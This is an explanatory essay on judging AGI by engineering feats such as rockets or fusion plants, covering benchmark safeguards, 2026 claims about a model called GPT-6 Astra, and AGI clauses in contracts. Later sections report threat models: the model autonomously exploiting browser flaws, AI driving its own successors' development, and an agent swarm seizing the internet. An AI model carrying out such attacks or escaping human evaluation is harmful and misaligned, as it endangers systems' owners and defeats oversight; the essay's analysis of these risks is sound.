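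Judges should consider how much a system had to add to earlier work. They shouldn't disqualify a design just for using such work, since human engineers do the same. In First Proof's second round, three systems solved one problem by adapting a mathematician's published proof of a similar result. Some reused the labels in his diagrams without citing him. Adapting the proof was real mathematical work, but it was weaker evidence of originality than the novel argument one system found for a problem about random processes.

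Several precautions from these mathematical tests would also work in engineering:

- Epoch gives its AI systems no internet access, only an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Engineers could prepare a similar library of textbooks and standards.
- First Proof asked contributors not to discuss their problems with AI, except through services that keep no data. A company would have to ask the same of its engineers and suppliers.
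- Once somebody solves a problem, Epoch can leave it out when comparing models whose training ended after that date. An organiser could do this with valve designs too.

The last precaution gradually uses up the test's problems. If 17 of 68 become unusable in two months, the organisers have to keep finding new ones.

### Counting the failures

Companies can also make an AI look much better than it is by announcing only its successes. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures, so nobody knows the success rate. Suppose an AI has a 3% chance of designing a working pump on each attempt. A company that makes 100 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. If it shows only the pump that works, the AI will look like a reliable pump designer.

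The superconductor protocol has the same weakness if entrants can submit as many recipes as they like. A dud has a 0.7% chance of passing under the rule that two of three laboratories must agree. If an AI submits 100 duds, the chance that at least one passes is about 52%. A limit of three recipes reduces that chance to about 2%.

The organisers should register every attempt before it starts and publish all the results. They should let an AI generate thousands of ideas, because good engineers also discard most of theirs. But the AI should have to choose its own final design, within the budget, before it sees the judges' results. If people choose the best of its designs, they are doing part of the engineering.

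Choosing the problems after seeing what an AI can do would create a similar bias. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on conjectures sampled at random from recent papers. The organiser of an engineering test could collect 50 problems from different industries, keep them secret and draw a few at random on the day the test begins.

### Smaller tasks that judges could mark now

Instead of a whole machine, judges could test a subsystem, such as a rocket's landing leg, one finger of a robot hand or a section of a fusion plant's cooling system. They could drop a weight on the leg, close the finger 800,000 times, or pump hot fluid through the pipes for six months. Each test is cheap enough to repeat. But somebody else has already decided how the subsystem must fit the rest of the machine, and that decision is a large part of the difficulty of the four feats.

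The test could also borrow First Proof's method and use a problem that a company has solved privately. Suppose a pump manufacturer fixed a persistent leak two years ago and never published how. An AI would get what the company's engineers had at the start, including the drawings, test data and budget. The judges would then build the AI's solution and run it beside the engineers' solution on the company's test rig.

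With this arrangement, the judges know that a solution exists, and they can take the human-team baseline from the company's records instead of hiring a team. If four engineers needed five months and three prototypes, the AI can have the same. It shouldn't have to find the same fix, because a different one that leaks less is better.

Private problems have weaknesses too. A company may be unwilling to reveal its secrets, and each problem is safe to use only until its answer becomes public. The comparison also favors the human engineers, because companies will offer problems their engineers solved rather than ones they gave up on. Including a few problems the company failed to solve would make the comparison fairer, although nobody could guarantee that these have solutions.

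Small private problems may also become too easy. In the third round of results from First Proof (2026), published on 14 October, GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of 10 problems for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, an academic system that calls Astra many times and checks its work, solved 9 for $1,888. All ten problems had human solutions of at most 12 pages. An engineering test could stay difficult for longer by moving from a leaking valve to a whole pump and then to an engine, as long as companies had solved such problems in private.

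These tests also measure how well an AI solves a problem that somebody has already identified. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can come up with interesting new conjectures. Engineering tests could at least partly fix this, because companies usually learn about a problem from a complaint rather than a specification. The judges could give the AI the original email, in which a customer might complain only that the pump is noisy on cold mornings, instead of telling it to redesign a seal. The AI would have to work out what to measure, and it might find nothing wrong with the seal.

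## What does the test say about the AGI claims of 2026, and would it give warning in time?

The engineering test neither supports nor refutes the claims that AGI arrived in 2026, because apparently nobody has asked GPT-6 Astra to attempt any of the four feats. The test would probably come too late to serve as a warning of dangerous AI.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch, its president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back and decide that AGI was created "about this time", perhaps with this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He also said he personally thought AGI was here. About five months earlier, he had considered himself "70 to 80% there" (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*). OpenAI's launch materials don't formally claim AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate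 as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

Three days later Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted that "AGI has arrived". The post was at least partly an advertisement for chips. In it he also said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia units and that 400,000 more chips were coming, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). Shortly before the post, he had said that AGI doesn't matter as a term, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'*.

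Sam Altman said at a conference in Abu Dhabi in early November that AI was mostly less smart than the smartest scientists at the start of the year, and "now it's mostly smarter than them" (Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human*). This is much closer to a claim of superintelligence than Brockman's or Huang's claims are, so the engineering test suits it better. If Altman is right, Astra should at least be able to compete with good teams of materials scientists in a search for superconductors.

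Gary Marcus objected that Huang had given no evidence and no definitions. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports Marcus's estimate that Astra meets only one or two of the ten criteria he proposed with Miles Brundage, well below their threshold of eight. The consultancy Forrester replied, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, that Marcus had helped to develop an earlier definition of AGI and then switched to tasks that sometimes look more like superintelligence. The same complaint could be made about a test that requires a fusion plant.

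### Comparing Astra with older tests

On 10 September AGI Society published a comparison of Astra against tests that researchers had proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. Its table lists what each test evaluates and what Astra achieved. The table has evidence only from earlier GPT models for the imitation game, which tests human-like conversation, and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't account for.

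The review concludes that Astra's results are evidence for several proposed components of general intelligence, that nobody has directly tested Astra on other components, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. None of the tests the review describes is an engineering feat. The closest is probably Nils Nilsson's employment test, which measures whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do, and engineering is only one of those jobs.

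The review also warns against giving one system credit for another's work. Days after the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. The same confusion could easily arise in a rocket project if one model designed the engine and another wrote the report.

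Astra's most impressive result is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments that an AI must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with standard software that lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with software that also preserves its internal reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar rules quickly, but the rules never change and every environment has a definite goal. Engineers on a fusion project have to decide what to measure, and their test equipment may be faulty.

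### Has any AI passed the engineering test?

By late 2026 no laboratory had confirmed a room-temperature superconductor at ordinary pressure, and no fusion plant had sold electricity, so no AI can have completed either feat with physical validation. The other two are harder to judge, because reusable rockets and humanoid robots already exist and companies seldom publish who designed each part. But the nearest known results fall far short. Software designs LEAP 71's rocket engines from rules that people wrote, and the AI-designed robots that can walk have no hands.

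If passing the test is necessary for AGI, nobody can yet say whether Astra meets that condition. Live Science describes demonstrations in which Astra wrote code for 3D models and laid out circuit boards, but these tasks are a tiny part of designing a rocket. Its score of 48.3% on PLE, the benchmark of billable engineering jobs, suggests that it would fail to design a whole rocket.

Even if Astra could do it, nobody could have found out by December. At one flight every two months, a rocket that needed as many flights as Starship to reach orbit would not have got there until early 2029. OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra by November 2026, so the result would have applied to a model that few people still used.

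### Why the test would be a late warning

Some people want a test of AGI so that they know when AI is becoming dangerous. A delay of several years is a serious fault in such a test, particularly if the danger doesn't depend on building anything.

Cyberattacks are the clearest example. OpenAI says Astra is its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its internal safety framework. Business Standard says such a model can find unknown vulnerabilities in well-defended systems and build working attacks largely by itself. OpenAI says that during testing Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs programs on web pages in Google's Chrome browser.

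Astra didn't need a factory for this. An AI can copy the software it wants to attack, try an idea, see within seconds or minutes whether it worked, and try again thousands of times. A failed attempt wastes almost no money or time, whereas a failed rocket wastes millions of dollars and months of work. An AI also doesn't have to be general to be good at attacks, so it could be dangerous without being AGI by anyone's definition.

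AI research is similar because its product is also software. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, so the exact numbers deserve some suspicion. The research still needs chips and electricity, and large training runs take a long time. But AI companies already have the chips, while a fusion company has to build its reactor before testing it.

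If AI systems get good enough at this work, they could develop their successors with little human help, a process called recursive self-improvement. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that AI can't do this yet, though Anthropic has warned that it could happen before people are ready. Anthropic's October filing to sell shares to the public mentions the possibility that AI progresses "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Companies routinely list every risk they can think of in such filings, so including this one doesn't show that Anthropic thinks it likely. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets recursive self-improvement as the company's core business plan, which makes the warning harder to dismiss as a formality.

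Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a more definite warning in September, according to Boston 25 News. He estimated that within six months to a year, AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that seizes control of the whole internet. He may be wrong, but if he is right, the danger could arrive by September 2027, before anyone could finish testing a new AI-designed rocket and many years before an AI-designed fusion plant could run.

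### Does a definition have to be an alarm?

A supporter of the engineering test can reply that it is meant to define AGI, not to warn people about it. A storm becomes a hurricane when its sustained winds reach 119 km/h. Forecasters tell people to leave before then, and that doesn't make the definition wrong.

This reply is correct, but it works only if people have a separate alarm and heed it. OpenAI's Critical level is one such alarm, since it depends on what a model can do to computer systems and doesn't mention AGI. But a politician or investor might hear that AI still can't design a rocket, conclude that AGI is far away, and ignore the cybersecurity results.

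Engineering could provide an earlier signal if experts assessed designs instead of finished machines. They could review a rocket's design package years before the rocket flew. Their reviews would be less reliable than a test flight, but a warning can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Such a signal would matter most for dangers that require machines, such as AI systems that build and run their own factories. It would not warn of attacks on software.

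### Is AGI further away than fusion?

A post on the forum LessWrong, *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, directly compares the arrival dates of AGI and one of the four feats. Its author wrote it when the largest AI projects cost tens of millions of dollars. The argument has three premises about fusion:

- Physicists fully understand the laws that govern it.
- Scientists agree that an existing blueprint will work.
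- An international consortium has tens of billions of dollars to build it.

The author argued that AGI, by contrast, had no agreed theory of how it would work, that most experts thought existing designs would fail however large they became, and that its funding was about a thousand times smaller. The author concluded that AGI was no closer than commercial fusion and probably much further away.

Readers disputed nearly every step. One pointed out that fusion experts keep underestimating how long their work will take, while AI often progresses faster than experts expect. The author replied that people have been too optimistic about thinking machines since Charles Babbage designed mechanical computers in the 19th century. Another reader objected that scientists did not agree that tokamaks would provide useful energy. The author answered that nearly everyone who has studied fusion thinks a tokamak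 can achieve a plasma gain above 1. But a power plant needs a much higher gain.

A third objection was that unexpected developments often happen before well-understood plans are carried out. In the 1930s Hitler planned a railway with rails three metres apart, which required no major new technology. Nobody built it, but people did land on the Moon and invent smartphones. Another reader noted that fusion is easy in a bomb and hard only when someone has to control it. AGI might be more like the bomb, because it might sustain itself once it exists. But the same reader also pointed out that fusion happens naturally in every star, while nobody has observed intelligence anywhere but on Earth.

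The premise about money is badly out of date. thezvi reports that Anthropic alone has raised $141 billion, about 35 times as much as Commonwealth Fusion Systems. The premise about theory is still partly true, since there is no agreed theory of general intelligence. But AI companies have made a lot of progress without such a theory, just as engineers built useful steam engines before physicists understood heat.

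The comparison also depends on what counts as arrival. The National Ignition Facility achieved a plasma gain above 1 in 2022, and Brockman thinks AGI had arrived by September 2026. Fusion came first by those generous standards, but neither has arrived by strict ones. If an AI must design a working fusion plant before it counts as AGI, nobody can confirm AGI before there is a fusion plant. The post's conclusion would then be true almost by definition, but we couldn't use it to predict when AI will be able to do most office work or break into a bank.

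### When money depends on AGI

For several years a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the agreement between the two companies from 2019:

| Date | How the companies would decide | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No public test | Microsoft would license only "pre-AGI" technology |
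| 2023 | Reportedly, whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel of experts verifies it | Payments to Microsoft, its access to research methods, and some exclusive rights |
| April 2026 | No decision needed | Nothing |

The terms of October 2025 gave OpenAI and Microsoft opposite incentives. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI (Microsoft, 2025), so OpenAI could save money by declaring AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the claim. A panel was a sensible way to settle this, but its members would still have needed a definition they could apply.

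In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the AGI condition in their contract with fixed dates. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments to it would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence runs through 2032. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there is no longer a panel or any duty to announce AGI. So when Brockman said about four months later that AGI was here, it did not change what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

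Amazon's investment in OpenAI may involve a similar condition. The Standard's *Amazon's US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* relays a report that $35 billion would depend on OpenAI either going public or reaching an AGI milestone. Reuters could not verify the report. Later filings contain a milestone that would require Amazon to invest within five business days, but GeekWire found that its definition is blacked out, so outsiders can't tell whether it relates to AGI.

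A feat would be much easier to verify in such a contract, because a judge can see whether a rocket landed. But the parties would still argue about how much of the design came from the AI. OpenAI could also pay for a specialised program that finds a superconductor and then claim to have reached AGI. To prevent this, the contract would have to require that the system be general, and the parties would need a panel to decide whether it was.

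Timing is an even bigger problem. Suppose Microsoft's rights ended in 2032 or when an AI-designed fusion plant began to sell electricity, whichever came first. The plant would almost certainly come later, so the clause would have the same effect as the date alone. A smaller feat could work well as an ordinary milestone. A customer could promise $10 million for an AI-designed engine that produces 200 kN of thrust for two minutes, and nobody would have to decide whether the AI was generally intelligent.

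Governments didn't have to decide whether Astra was AGI before its release either. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the American review of the model was voluntary and didn't count as advance approval, and that Europe has no check before release. If a future law applied safety rules only to AI that had designed a rocket or a fusion plant, it would exempt a model like Astra, which can already break into well-defended computer systems.
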